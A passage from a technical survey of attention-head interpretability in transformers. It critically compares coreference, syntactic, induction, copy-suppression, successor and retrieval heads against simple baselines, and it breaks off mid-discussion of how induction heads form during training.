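An early study shows how much the baselines matter. In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) trained a system on film subtitles to translate English into Russian, using the preceding sentence as context. Russian has masculine, feminine, neuter and plural forms for "it", and the right form depends on a noun that is often in the preceding sentence. The two sentences pass through separate encoders that share most of their weights. The system can then use information from the preceding sentence only through a single attention layer, which lets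 the words of the current sentence attend to it.

Voita and colleagues found test cases using CoreNLP, a Stanford language toolkit that includes a coreference system. They took sentences in which CoreNLP linked a pronoun to a noun in the previous sentence, and checked whether the word with the most attention was inside the noun phrase CoreNLP had picked. For "it", the word with the most attention was in that phrase 69% of the time. Picking a noun at random also matched CoreNLP 69% of the time, and picking the last noun matched it 72% of the time.

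The rules did so well because most of the previous sentences contained only one noun. A rule that always picks a noun cannot miss in such a sentence, while the attention can still land on a verb. The comparison becomes informative only when there is more than one noun to choose from:

| Agreement with CoreNLP | "it" | "you" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-attended word | 58% | 67% | 62% |
| Last noun | 52% | 29% | 35% |
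| First noun | 36% | 63% | 56% |
| Random noun | 40% | 42% | 39% |

The attention now beats every rule, though only by four to six points over the best rule for each pronoun.

CoreNLP makes mistakes, so Voita and colleagues also had people check 500 of the "it" cases, drawn at random from those with more than one noun. The assessors marked the antecedent or reported that there was none, and found one among the nouns of the previous sentence in 79% of cases. In those cases, the attention was right 72% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the last noun and 77% for CoreNLP.

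With 395 cases, the lead over the last noun is far too large to be chance, but the five-point gap between the attention and CoreNLP could be. The two also made different mistakes. Both were right in 53% of cases, only the attention in 19%, only CoreNLP in 24%, and neither in 4%. The earlier test had counted the attention as wrong whenever it alone was right, which explains most of the rise from 58% to 72%.

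The 72% comes from a favourable sample. CoreNLP had already linked every "it" to a noun in the previous sentence, and Voita and colleagues then dropped the cases where the assessors found no such noun. The figure therefore measures how well attention identifies the right noun when the previous sentence is known to contain it. It doesn't cover cases where "it" refers to something in its own sentence or has no antecedent.

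A version of the system without the previous sentence tended to translate "it" as masculine, the most frequent gender. As one would expect, access to the previous sentence helped least where the reference translation of the pronoun was masculine, adding only 0.3 BLEU, compared with 1.9 where it was neuter, 4.3 where it was plural and 4.8 where it was feminine (from 21.8 to 26.6). The gain on the general test set was 0.7. Since the attention layer is the only route from the previous sentence, it must be passing on information that helps with gender and number.

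None of this shows that a single self-attention head resolves anaphora. The weights link words in one sentence to words in another, whereas the 2017 pictures show weights between words of the same text. The weights are also averaged over all the heads in the layer, and the average can be highest on the antecedent even when no single head's weight is. Suppose one head gives 0.5 to the wrong noun and 0.4 to the antecedent, while another gives 0.5 to a verb and 0.4 to the antecedent. Neither head gives the antecedent its highest weight, but in the average the antecedent has 0.4 and the two wrong words have 0.25 each.

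### Single heads on ambiguous names

Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the GAP*, did score heads one at a time, and on harder material. Their GAP corpus contains 8,908 pairs of a pronoun and a name from Wikipedia. Each passage has a pronoun and the names of two people of the same gender, so gender doesn't help identify the right name. In one, a man called McFerran has a horse farm, and the text continues "After his death in 1885, John E. Green acquired the farm." The order of the names doesn't help either, because the first and second names are right about equally often.

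Webster and colleagues trained a transformer to translate English into German with the settings of the 2017 paper and fed it the GAP passages as source text. For each of the 48 encoder heads, they chose the name that attended most to the pronoun. The 2017 figure shows attention in the other direction, from the pronoun. They report F1, a score that combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of true links found.

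Forty-four of the heads scored between 45 and 48, about the same as choosing the nearest name. The best, head 7 of layer 3 (counting from zero), scored 55.0, and the runner-up, in the last layer, scored 52.9.

Webster and colleagues also built a classifier that could draw on all 48 heads. They used a statistical filter to keep the choices of the three most useful heads, then trained a small program on 908 labelled pairs to combine them. The first column of scores in the table is for answers chosen from all the people's names in the passage, and the second is for answers chosen from only the two marked names.

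| Method | Any name (F1) | Two names (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random name | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| Nearest name | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| Best single head | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| Classifier from 48 heads | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| Nearest name in the grammatical structure | 59.7 | 66.7 |
| Same grammatical role as the pronoun | 65.2 | 69.2 |

The last row gives results for a rule that matches a subject pronoun with a subject and an object pronoun with an object, and uses grammatical distance for other pronouns. It scores ten points higher than the best head in the first column.

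The head seems to do well mainly on pronouns that grammar makes easy to resolve. On Webster and colleagues' figures, it was right in 69% of the cases that the rule got right. The rule was wrong in 29.7% of all cases, and the head was right and the rule wrong in 13.4%, so the head got only 45% of the rule's errors right, roughly what choosing at random between two names would achieve. Webster and colleagues emphasise that the head gets a substantially different set of cases right from the rule.

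They also noticed during development that the heads best at coreference differed from one trained model to another. A location such as "head 7 of layer 3" therefore applies to only one set of trained weights, and retraining the 2017 model may not produce an anaphora head there.

The number of heads that attend to antecedents can also vary between models and tests. Mąka and colleagues measured the average attention weight from English pronouns to their antecedents in two translation models. In the smaller model, one of the 48 encoder heads put a large share of its attention on the antecedent. In the larger model, which has 192 encoder heads, one head did so on the English-to-German test and at least four did on the English-to-French test. The two tests use different sentences, which may explain some of the difference.

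### The coreference head in BERT

Clark and colleagues scored all 144 heads of the base-sized BERT model. They used CoNLL-2012, a standard collection of texts with coreference marked by hand, and cut each document to 128 tokens to save memory. For multi-word expressions, they used only the main word, such as "council" in "the city council". Where BERT's tokenizer split a word, they added up the attention weights going to its pieces and averaged the attention weights coming from them.

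The best head was head 5-4, the fourth in the fifth layer. It was compared with three rules and, loosely, with a neural network built for coreference. All figures are percentages. "Nominal" refers to phrases built on a common noun, such as "the company".

| Method | All | Pronoun | Proper name | Nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
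| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| BERT head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |
| Neural coreference system | 83 | – | – | – |

The rule-based system looks for an identical phrase, then for the same main word, then for a mention that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepts any mention. At each step it picks the nearest match. The neural system worked on whole documents and identified mentions differently, so its score of 83 is only roughly comparable.

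Head 5-4 comes close to the rule-based system, which is impressive for one component of a model trained without coreference labels. Clark and colleagues note that the head does particularly well on nominals, where it beats the same-word rule by 18 points, perhaps because it can match synonyms.

A rule that only looks for an earlier copy of the same word gets 47% of the pronouns right, because an earlier "he" counts as an antecedent of a later "he". The head gets 64%, 17 points more, so it isn't just matching words. But some of its correct answers surely come from such matches, and the published figures don't separate these from pronouns linked to a name or noun, so 64% can't be taken as the rate at which the head links pronouns to a name or noun.

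Cutting the documents to 128 tokens probably helped too, because it removes distant antecedents and leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. It would have helped the rules for the same reasons.

### Picking the best of 144

Head 5-4 scored highest of the 144 heads, and Clark and colleagues don't describe scoring it again on a separate set of documents. Some of its score could therefore be luck.

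A rough calculation shows how much chance could inflate the best head's score. Suppose all 144 heads had a true accuracy of 50% and were tested on 500 pronouns. The standard error of each score would be about 2.2 points. The highest of 144 independent scores is on average about 2.6 standard errors above the mean, so the best head would score about 56%, or 52% with 5,000 pronouns. Chance could not easily raise a head's score from 52% to 65%.

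The same reasoning applies to GAP, where Webster and colleagues chose their head on the development data they used to score it. With 48 heads and 2,000 passages, chance would put the best head about 2.5 points above the typical score of 46, but the best head scored 55. Choosing a head on one half of the documents and scoring it on the other half would remove the problem with almost no extra work.

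More seriously, selection can make a head look useful even in a model that has learned nothing. Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, repeated the CoNLL-2012 test on several models. The best head in an untrained version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with random weights scored 50% overall and 47% on pronouns.

That head was probably matching identical words. Two copies of a word enter the model as the same vector except for position information, and among many random heads, a few will happen to give high scores to pairs of similar vectors. The scores by type also support this explanation. The untrained head got 47% on pronouns, 60% on proper names and 41% on nominals, similar to the 47%, 67% and 40% for the same-word rule in Clark and colleagues' table.

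An untrained model is therefore a much stiffer baseline than the nearest mention. In Deshpande and Narasimhan's test, the best head of the trained BERT scored 68% on pronouns, 21 points above the best untrained head. Measured against the 29% for the nearest mention, it would seem to lead by 39. (The two studies' scores don't match exactly. BERT's best head got 70% overall here and 65% from Clark and colleagues.)

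### Reflexives and bridging

Reflexive pronouns, such as "himself", make a cleaner test than ordinary ones because grammar often leaves only one possible antecedent. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, generated 10,000 sentences for each of eight patterns and measured BERT's attention between the reflexive and the nouns. Their *confusion score* is

confusion = −log₂ (attention for the true antecedent / attention for all the candidate nouns)

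A score of 0 means that the antecedent gets all of the head's attention. An even split between two nouns gives a score of 1, and one among three gives about 1.6.

In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", "himself" can only refer to the lord, but the average score was 0.99, meaning attention was split almost evenly between the two nouns. Changing "prince" to "princess" lowered the score to 0.89, so a difference in gender helped a little. With a third noun, in "the lord that can hurt the princess could comfort the witch by himself", the score was 1.39, which corresponds to about 38% of the attention on the lord, compared with 33% for an even split. Scores tended to improve in later layers, but Lin and colleagues concluded that BERT's attention sometimes spreads to nouns that grammar rules out.

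Lin and colleagues averaged the attention of the twelve heads in each layer before calculating the score, so these results describe whole layers. If one head in every layer gave all of its attention to the lord and the other eleven split theirs evenly, the lord would get 6.5/12, or 54%, and the score would be 0.89. The result for the princess sentence could therefore come from one perfect reflexive head in each layer or from all the heads giving slightly more attention to the correct antecedent.

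Deshpande and Narasimhan tested single heads on 10,000 synthetic examples based on Lin and colleagues' work, though the example they print has an ordinary pronoun ("The CEO led her company to success"). BERT's best head found the antecedent 97% of the time. Averaging over a layer can evidently hide a very accurate head, at least on simple sentences.

*Bridging* is anaphora without coreference. In a passage about Poland's move away from socialism, "the economy" means the economy of Poland, but it doesn't refer to Poland itself. Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, examined 622 such expressions in BERT's 144 heads. A handful of heads, mostly in the last four layers, consistently gave the antecedent a good share of their attention, though the share fell as the distance between the expression and its antecedent grew.

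Pandit and Hou measured the share of attention that went to the antecedent, not how often the antecedent received the most attention, and they didn't compare the heads with simple rules. The pairs that the heads linked easily were close in meaning, such as "house" and "basement" or "disease" and "infection". In the difficult pairs, the link depended on the context, as when "chairman" meant the chairman of a company named earlier. A head that attends between words on similar topics would produce much the same results, so they are weak evidence that any head handles bridging specifically. Pandit and Hou also used a fill-in-the-blank task to test whole models rather than individual heads, and the best result was 28.05% of antecedents correct.

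### Good models without a good coreference head

Deshpande and Narasimhan trained models that are a counterexample, or close to one, to the idea that a language model needs an accurate coreference head to predict words well. To speed up training, they added a penalty that pushed some heads towards fixed patterns, such as attending to the next, previous or first token. The penalty was strong at the start and shrank to zero by the end, and it did make training faster.

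The table compares their 12-layer models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts hidden words, so lower is better. The other columns give the accuracy of the best head.

| Model | Loss | CoNLL-2012, all | CoNLL-2012, pronouns | Synthetic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.0 | 50% | 47% | 27% |
| Ordinary training | 2.47 | 68% | 69% | 87% |
| Half the heads guided | 2.29 | 28% | 32% | 84% |
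| All the heads guided | 2.31 | 21% | 21% | 0% |

Both guided models predict words better than the ordinary one, but on CoNLL-2012 their best heads do worse than the best head of an untrained model. Deshpande and Narasimhan conclude that a model can be good at language modelling without a single head that models coreference.

The case that no head links pronouns to their antecedents is convincing for the model with every head guided. The model with half its heads guided still had such a head, which found 84% of the antecedents in the synthetic sentences.

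It also doesn't follow that the guided models handle pronouns without attending to antecedents. Antecedent selection accuracy depends only on the largest weight, so a head that gives 0.6 to the first token and 0.3 to the antecedent scores zero, although it may be copying plenty of information from the antecedent. The information could also reach the pronoun in two steps, through a word in between. And the loss is an average over all kinds of words, few of which are pronouns. Deshpande and Narasimhan didn't test whether the guided models choose the right pronoun, so the models may have become worse at pronouns while improving on other words.

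### Decoder models

All of these measurements come from encoders, and the same count needs some adjustment for a decoder. A decoder has to predict "he" or "she" before the pronoun is in the text, so the relevant attention may run from the word just before it. The first token also attracts so much attention in models such as GPT-2 that many heads will score at or near zero if researchers leave it among the candidates. Clark and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem in BERT by ignoring the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

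Two recent studies of decoders select heads by intervention instead. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) replaces each head's output at the last position with its output on a different text, and ranks the heads by how much this changes the predicted pronoun. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) also finds heads by intervention, then reports that two of them attend to the candidate antecedents. Ranking heads by intervention measures how much the prediction depends on each head, not how often the head attends to an antecedent.

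## Other functions found in attention heads

To score a pronoun head, someone must first decide which noun each pronoun refers to. Some other functions don't require this judgement, such as attending to the previous token, which a program can check on any text. At the other extreme, a label such as "inference" doesn't specify where a head should attend or what it should write, so it is hard to say what would count as a mistake.

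### Position and word frequency

Positional heads follow the simplest rule, attending to the token at a fixed distance. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, call a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice that position was always the previous or the next token. They trained Transformers of the 2017 base size to translate English into Russian, German and French, and the positional heads' largest weight averaged above 0.8 in every model. Clark and colleagues found similar heads in BERT, including four that on average give more than half of their attention to the previous token and five that do the same for the next token.

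Voita and colleagues also noticed that one head in the first layer of each translation model contributed far more to the predictions than its neighbours. They measured this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output score back through the network and divides the credit among the components. The head attends to the rarest word in the sentence. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest token in 66% of sentences and one of the two rarest in 83%, leaving out sentences made up entirely of very common tokens. Subtitles average eight tokens, so a random pick would find the rarest about one time in eight. But rare words are mostly names and nouns, so a rule such as "attend to a noun" might explain part of the 66%, and Voita and colleagues don't compare the head with such a rule.

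### Induction heads

If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

Suppose the text so far is "Marie Curie won the prize. Marie", with each name a single token. To predict "Curie", a head at the second "Marie" has to find the earlier "Curie". Nothing about the word "Curie" itself marks it as the right target, but the word before it does. Two heads working together can use this:

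1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Curie" attends to "Marie" and adds information about it to the residual stream. It does the same at every position, so each token now carries a trace of the one before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Marie" has a query that matches the trace "the previous token was Marie". Only "Curie" carries that trace, so the head attends there.
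3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Curie" and so raises its *logit*, the score from which the model calculates a word's probability of coming next.

In the earlier notation, let x_i be the vector at the second "Marie", x_j the vector at "Curie" and x_{j−1} the vector at the first "Marie". If the previous-token head gives all its weight to the token before, the vector at "Curie" becomes x_j + (W_O W_V) x_{j−1}. Leaving aside what the first layer adds at the second "Marie", the induction head's score for "Curie" is

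x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j + x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K)(W_O W_V) x_{j−1}

where W_Q and W_K belong to the induction head, and W_O and W_V to the previous-token head. The term with x_{j−1} compares "Marie" with "Marie". A model with one layer lacks this term, because no earlier head has moved anything to "Curie".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads as heads that show both prefix matching and copying on random tokens. They draw 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times and put a start token in front. The *prefix-matching score* is the average attention weight from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. The copying score measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with the other tokens in the sequence.

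Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a high score must come from the repetition. Without the start token, some heads that match prefixes on real text get misleadingly low scores. The test measures what a head can do, but not how often it does this on ordinary text. The induction metric in HeadVis is closer to a measure of that frequency.

Olsson and colleagues also argue that induction heads may account for most *in-context learning*, meaning that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones. They measure it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. In large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the ability appear together during training, and they rate that evidence as only medium in strength. The argument also needs a looser rule, under which the head completes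 a pattern when the new A merely resembles the old one. Researchers can't test this rule with random repeated tokens, and it is harder to refute because they have to decide what counts as a resemblance.

### Copy suppression

Induction heads make models repeat earlier text, and some other heads reduce this repetition. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in the smallest GPT-2 model, head 7 of layer 10. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which leaves more probability for "war".

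McDougall and colleagues tested each circuit's part of the rule across the model's whole vocabulary, using only the weights. In the OV circuit, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 84.7% of cases. In the QK circuit, the query for a predicted token scored highest with that token's own key 95.7% of the time. These tests assume that each position holds information about a single token, which is rarely true in a running model.

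They then tested the rule on OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data. They kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the logit of the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model currently thinks most likely to come next. They replaced everything else with averages. To compare the model's predictions before and after, they used KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

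effect explained = 1 − D_rule / D_mean

D_rule is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_mean is the divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct contribution to the output. The result was 76.9%, which means that deleting everything the head does except copy suppression disturbs the predictions only 23% as much as deleting all of it.

This is unusually good evidence for specificity because the passages are ordinary text that nobody selected to suit the rule. But it is a little less complete than it looks, since the test takes the strength of suppression from the head's own attention weights, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

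### Successor heads

A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) test a head's OV circuit by passing a token through the model's embedding and first feed-forward network, then through the head's OV matrices, and reading off the logits. The head's *successor score* is the share of tokens for which the next item in the series gets a higher logit than any other item, measured across eight kinds of series including numbers, days, months and letters. A head counts as a successor head if it scores above one half. Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

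They also found that, in Pythia-1.4B, the vectors that reach the head contain features for the last digit of an item's place in its series, so "2", "32", "February" and "second" share one. Subtracting the feature for five from "fifth" and adding the feature for seven made the head produce "eighth" instead of "sixth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, edits like this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They mostly failed when the new digit was lower, because the head is generally biased towards larger values, and they didn't work for days or letters.

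A head's successor score doesn't show what the head mostly does. Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages and measured where its successor head improved the model's predictions. Succession, such as going from "Monday" to "Tuesday", accounted for 38% of the improvement, and much of the rest came from other behaviours such as completing acronyms.

A search based on attention can also find different heads than a search based on the OV circuit. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened three models with about a billion active parameters for heads that attend to the current token, as a successor head would when incrementing that token. The best candidates in OLMo and OLMoE gave the current token at least 78% of their attention. The best candidate in Pythia 1B gave it 7% and the previous token 91%. The paper concludes that Pythia's successor mechanism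 has a different structure. But the screen doesn't test whether a head increments anything, so in Pythia it may have picked a previous-token head and missed the successor head.

### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy an answer out of a long document. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced them using the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a researcher hides a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks the model about it. According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a head retrieves a token if its largest attention weight falls on that token in the hidden sentence just as the model writes the same token. The head's *retrieval score* is the share of the sentence's tokens that it retrieves, so a head that retrieves five tokens out of 20 scores 0.25.

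An induction head would also score well. If the hidden sentence mentions San Francisco and the model has just written "San", the head would attend to "Francisco" in that sentence and copy it. A high score therefore shows that a head takes part in copying, but not how it finds the right place in the document.

The 2024 paper reports that models derived from the same base model, for example by training it on longer texts or for chat, keep the same retrieval heads. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether the heads also stay the same across languages by repeating the search in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. Of the retrieval heads they found, 57.6% qualified in all five languages in Qwen2.5-7B, 45.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and 41.5% in Phi-3.5. The threshold for qualifying was only 0.01, and 203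 of Qwen's 784 heads met it in at least one language, so most of these heads may not be specialized for retrieval.

Patel and colleagues then put the document and the question in different languages and looked for heads that attend to a word while the model writes its translation. They call these *retrieval-transition heads*. The rule has become less exact, because "the same token" is now "a token with the same meaning", and they relied on another language model to match the two. (Its matches got an F1 of 0.76 against human annotation.)

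Masking the top 25 retrieval-transition heads cut Llama's accuracy on reasoning tests by an average of 37.3 points, compared with 19.5 for the top 25 ordinary retrieval heads. Each question and answer was in one language, so the tests didn't involve translation. Even in English, accuracy on one test fell from 43.6% to 11.4%. Patel and colleagues argue that models reason in an internal space close to English and then convert the result, which could explain the losses in other languages. The loss in English suggests that the heads also do something the translation rule doesn't describe.

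### Grammatical relations

A syntactic head links words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Checking that a head does this requires a parse of the sentence, which depends on how one chooses to analyse grammar. For a possessive such as "the dog's tail", the standard labels link "tail" with "dog", but one BERT head picks out the "'s" instead. Clark and colleagues decided to count this as correct.

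Grammatically related words are often a predictable distance apart, so the usual baseline for judging whether a head tracks syntax always picks the word at the most common distance. Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic if its accuracy is at least 10% above that baseline. In their English-to-Russian subtitle model, one head linked objects to their verbs 84% of the time, against a baseline of 46%. The best head for linking adjectives and nouns scored 81%, against a baseline of 80%, so a fixed distance explains nearly all of that head's accuracy.

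Their results for subjects may help explain why such heads form. The best head for finding a verb's subject scored 77% in the subtitle model but 45% in a model trained on WMT data, a standard translation dataset. Subtitles often use "I" and "you", and Russian verbs change their endings to agree with the subject. Voita and colleagues suggest that finding the subject is therefore more important for translating subtitles. However, the subtitle model also had more than twice as many training sentences.

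Clark and colleagues also scored BERT's heads on newspaper text with hand-labelled grammar. The table gives the best head for some of the relations and compares its accuracy with that of always picking the word at the best fixed distance.

| Relation | Example | Head | Accuracy | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle and verb | gave **up** | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Determiner and noun | **the** old dog | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
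| Object and verb | saw the **dog** | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | **was** seen | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | **in** the park | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun | **stone** wall | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | the **dog** barked | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The 99.1% for particles is less impressive than the 86.8%, because particles nearly always come directly after their verbs. On noun pairs such as "stone wall", head 4-10 does no better than a rule that picks the next word. On passives it is right twice as often as that rule, so it does more than attend to the next word, although the noun result alone would suggest otherwise.

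Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on larger models with 384 heads each. BERT's best head again did well on objects, scoring 86.4% against 40.5% for always picking the word at a fixed distance. It did less well on subjects, at 60.7% against 40.4%. The best head in an untrained copy scored only 12.9% on objects and 16.8% on subjects. Matching identical words, which probably helped untrained models with coreference, is of little use for finding objects and subjects.

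The last row of the table shows that BERT has no general grammar head. Htut and colleagues looked for such a head more directly by turning each head's attention weights into a complete parse of the sentence. They treated each weight as the strength of a link between two words and used an algorithm to find the tree with the highest total. The best trees were only slightly better than a chain that links each word to its neighbour, even though only the algorithm started from the correct root word.

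Different heads seem to capture different parts of grammar. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to combine the attention weights of all 144 heads, and it correctly identified which word each word depends on grammatically 77% of the time. The classifier also used word vectors from another system, so its accuracy can't be attributed to the heads alone.

### Pruning a translation model

High accuracy on a relation doesn't show that the model needs the head. To find out which heads their translation models could do without, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate g_i, a number between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

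loss = translation loss + λ Σ (1 − P(g_i = 0))

During this training, the gates take random values, and P(g_i = 0) is the probability that gate i is shut. The sum is the expected number of open gates, so a larger λ shuts more of them. By the end, nearly every gate was either almost certain to be fully open or almost certain to be shut, so Voita and colleagues could delete the heads with shut gates. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that it couldn't take over the encoder's functions.

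Deleting 44 of the 48 encoder heads in the subtitle model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.25, even though at least two of the six layers had no attention heads left. The WMT model, which handles longer sentences, needed ten heads to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model.

The heads left after pruning mostly had recognisable functions. With 17 encoder heads left, the subtitle model still had positional heads, a rare-word head and heads for every grammatical relation that Voita and colleagues had identified. With fewer heads, functions began to move between heads, and some positional heads started to track grammatical relations too. Because the encoder adapted as it lost heads, the results show that an encoder can learn to work with a few heads, but the original model may have depended on some of the heads that pruning removed.

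They also applied pruning to all 144 heads of the English-to-Russian WMT model together. For comparison, they trained new models that had the smaller number of heads from the start.

| Encoder heads | Decoder heads | Decoder-to-encoder heads | All heads | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 48 | 144 | – | 29.6 |
| 14 | 31 | 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
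| 12 | 21 | 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 8 | 13 | 15 | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

Pruning removed encoder heads first. The pruned models beat models trained from scratch in every comparison, which suggests that a model benefits from having many heads while it learns, even if it can later lose most of them. Voita and colleagues think heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few.

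Pruning says little about anaphora heads, since Voita and colleagues didn't test for them and few of the words that BLEU counts are pronouns.

### Function-vector heads

Function-vector heads have no defining rule about which words they link. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", the output of such a head represents the task of giving the opposite. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, insert the average into a prompt with scrambled examples, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer. This directly tests what the head's output can do, but it doesn't show how the head derives the task from the examples.

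*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares function-vector heads with induction heads in a range of models, including seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It finds that the two are distinct but correlated. The difference matters when a prompt ends in "open:". An induction head that follows the strict rule can only repeat what came after an earlier "open", whereas a representation of the task could help the model produce "closed" even if neither word has occurred earlier in the prompt.

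### Inference, decision-making and other broad labels

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) assign heads to much broader functions. They had GPT-4o split reasoning problems into smaller questions and give each question one of eight labels: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference or decision-making. Human annotators checked the labels and corrected some. The final dataset has 3,402 questions.

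While a model answered each question, Ma and colleagues recorded the output of every head at the five tokens of the answer that another OpenAI model had chosen as most important. They trained a classifier to predict the question's label from these outputs, and calculated how much each head contributed to the classifier's prediction of each label. An "inference head" is therefore a head whose output helps a classifier recognise questions labelled "inference". Llama 3.1 8B has 139 inference heads out of 1,024.

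To test whether the model uses these heads, they shrank the heads' values to a thousandth and did the same to an equal number of random heads. They measured accuracy as the share of answers that stayed close to the model's original answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, shrinking the retrieval heads left 8% of retrieval answers close to the original, compared with 85% for random heads. The gap was much smaller for inference, at 53% compared with 70%. For decision-making, the figures were 5% and 91%, but these percentages would fit a test of only 22 questions.

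In some cases the labelled heads mattered no more than random ones. Masking the calculation heads of Llama 3.2 3B left 80% of its calculation answers intact, while masking random heads left only 70%. The labels also overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the *retrieval* heads left 33% of knowledge-recall answers intact, which is fewer than the 38% left by masking the recall heads themselves. (On COMET, a graded measure of similarity, the order is reversed.)

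The large effects are decent evidence that the models depend on some of these groups of heads, but it is much less clear what the heads do. Researchers can test the induction rule by predicting where a head will attend in a new passage and which word it will promote, but they can't derive such predictions from the label "inference". That label depends on how GPT-4o and the annotators sorted one set of questions, and a different set might pick out different heads.

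The classifier can also use any difference between the groups of questions, even one unrelated to reasoning. Calculation questions contain more numbers, so a successor head or a head that copies digits might well count as a calculation head. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a model with its calculation heads masked gives 100 as the answer to 27 × 4. Masking could have removed the model's ability to multiply or its ability to keep track of the digits.

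## How heads acquire their functions during training

All heads in a layer have query, key, value and output matrices of the same sizes, which the training software initially fills with small random numbers. The software then runs the model on text and calculates the *gradient*, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

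If two heads in a layer started with identical weights, they would produce the same output and get the same gradient, so they would stay identical throughout training. Random starting weights prevent this. One head will happen to be slightly better than the others at some useful job, and training tends to enlarge the advantage.

A toy calculation shows how. Suppose a job needs a total contribution of 1, and two heads can supply it. A head is useful only if its QK circuit finds the right token and its OV circuit writes the right thing, so let its contribution be the product of two numbers, one for each circuit. To keep things simple, let the two numbers be equal, so that head 1 contributes w₁² and head 2 contributes w₂². Then

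loss = (1 − w₁² − w₂²)²

gradient for w₁ = −4w₁ (1 − w₁² − w₂²)

and likewise for w₂. Each number grows in proportion to its own size and to the part of the job that remains undone. If w₁ starts at 0.02 and w₂ at 0.01, w₁ stays twice as large as w₂, and the heads end up contributing 0.8 and 0.2. At that point the gradient for this job is zero. Nothing pushes head 2 to do more of it, so other errors determine how its weights change from then on. But nothing removes its 0.2 either, so some duplication should survive training.

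### The sudden appearance of induction heads

Induction heads are the best-studied case. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of 34 decoder-only models during training and scored every head for prefix matching. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for the large models is perhaps 1 or 2% of the way through training.

In-context learning improved in the same window. Before it, the models' loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. (A nat is the unit of loss, and a gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the 500th token about e^0.4, or 1.5, times the probability it gives the 50th.) The overall loss curve also has a visible bump in this window, the only time in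 training when the loss starts to fall faster. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

Most of the predictions that changed were ones an induction head would affect. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had occurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

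Two things that happen together may still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They removed the need for a separate previous-token head by mixing each token's key with the key of the token before it:

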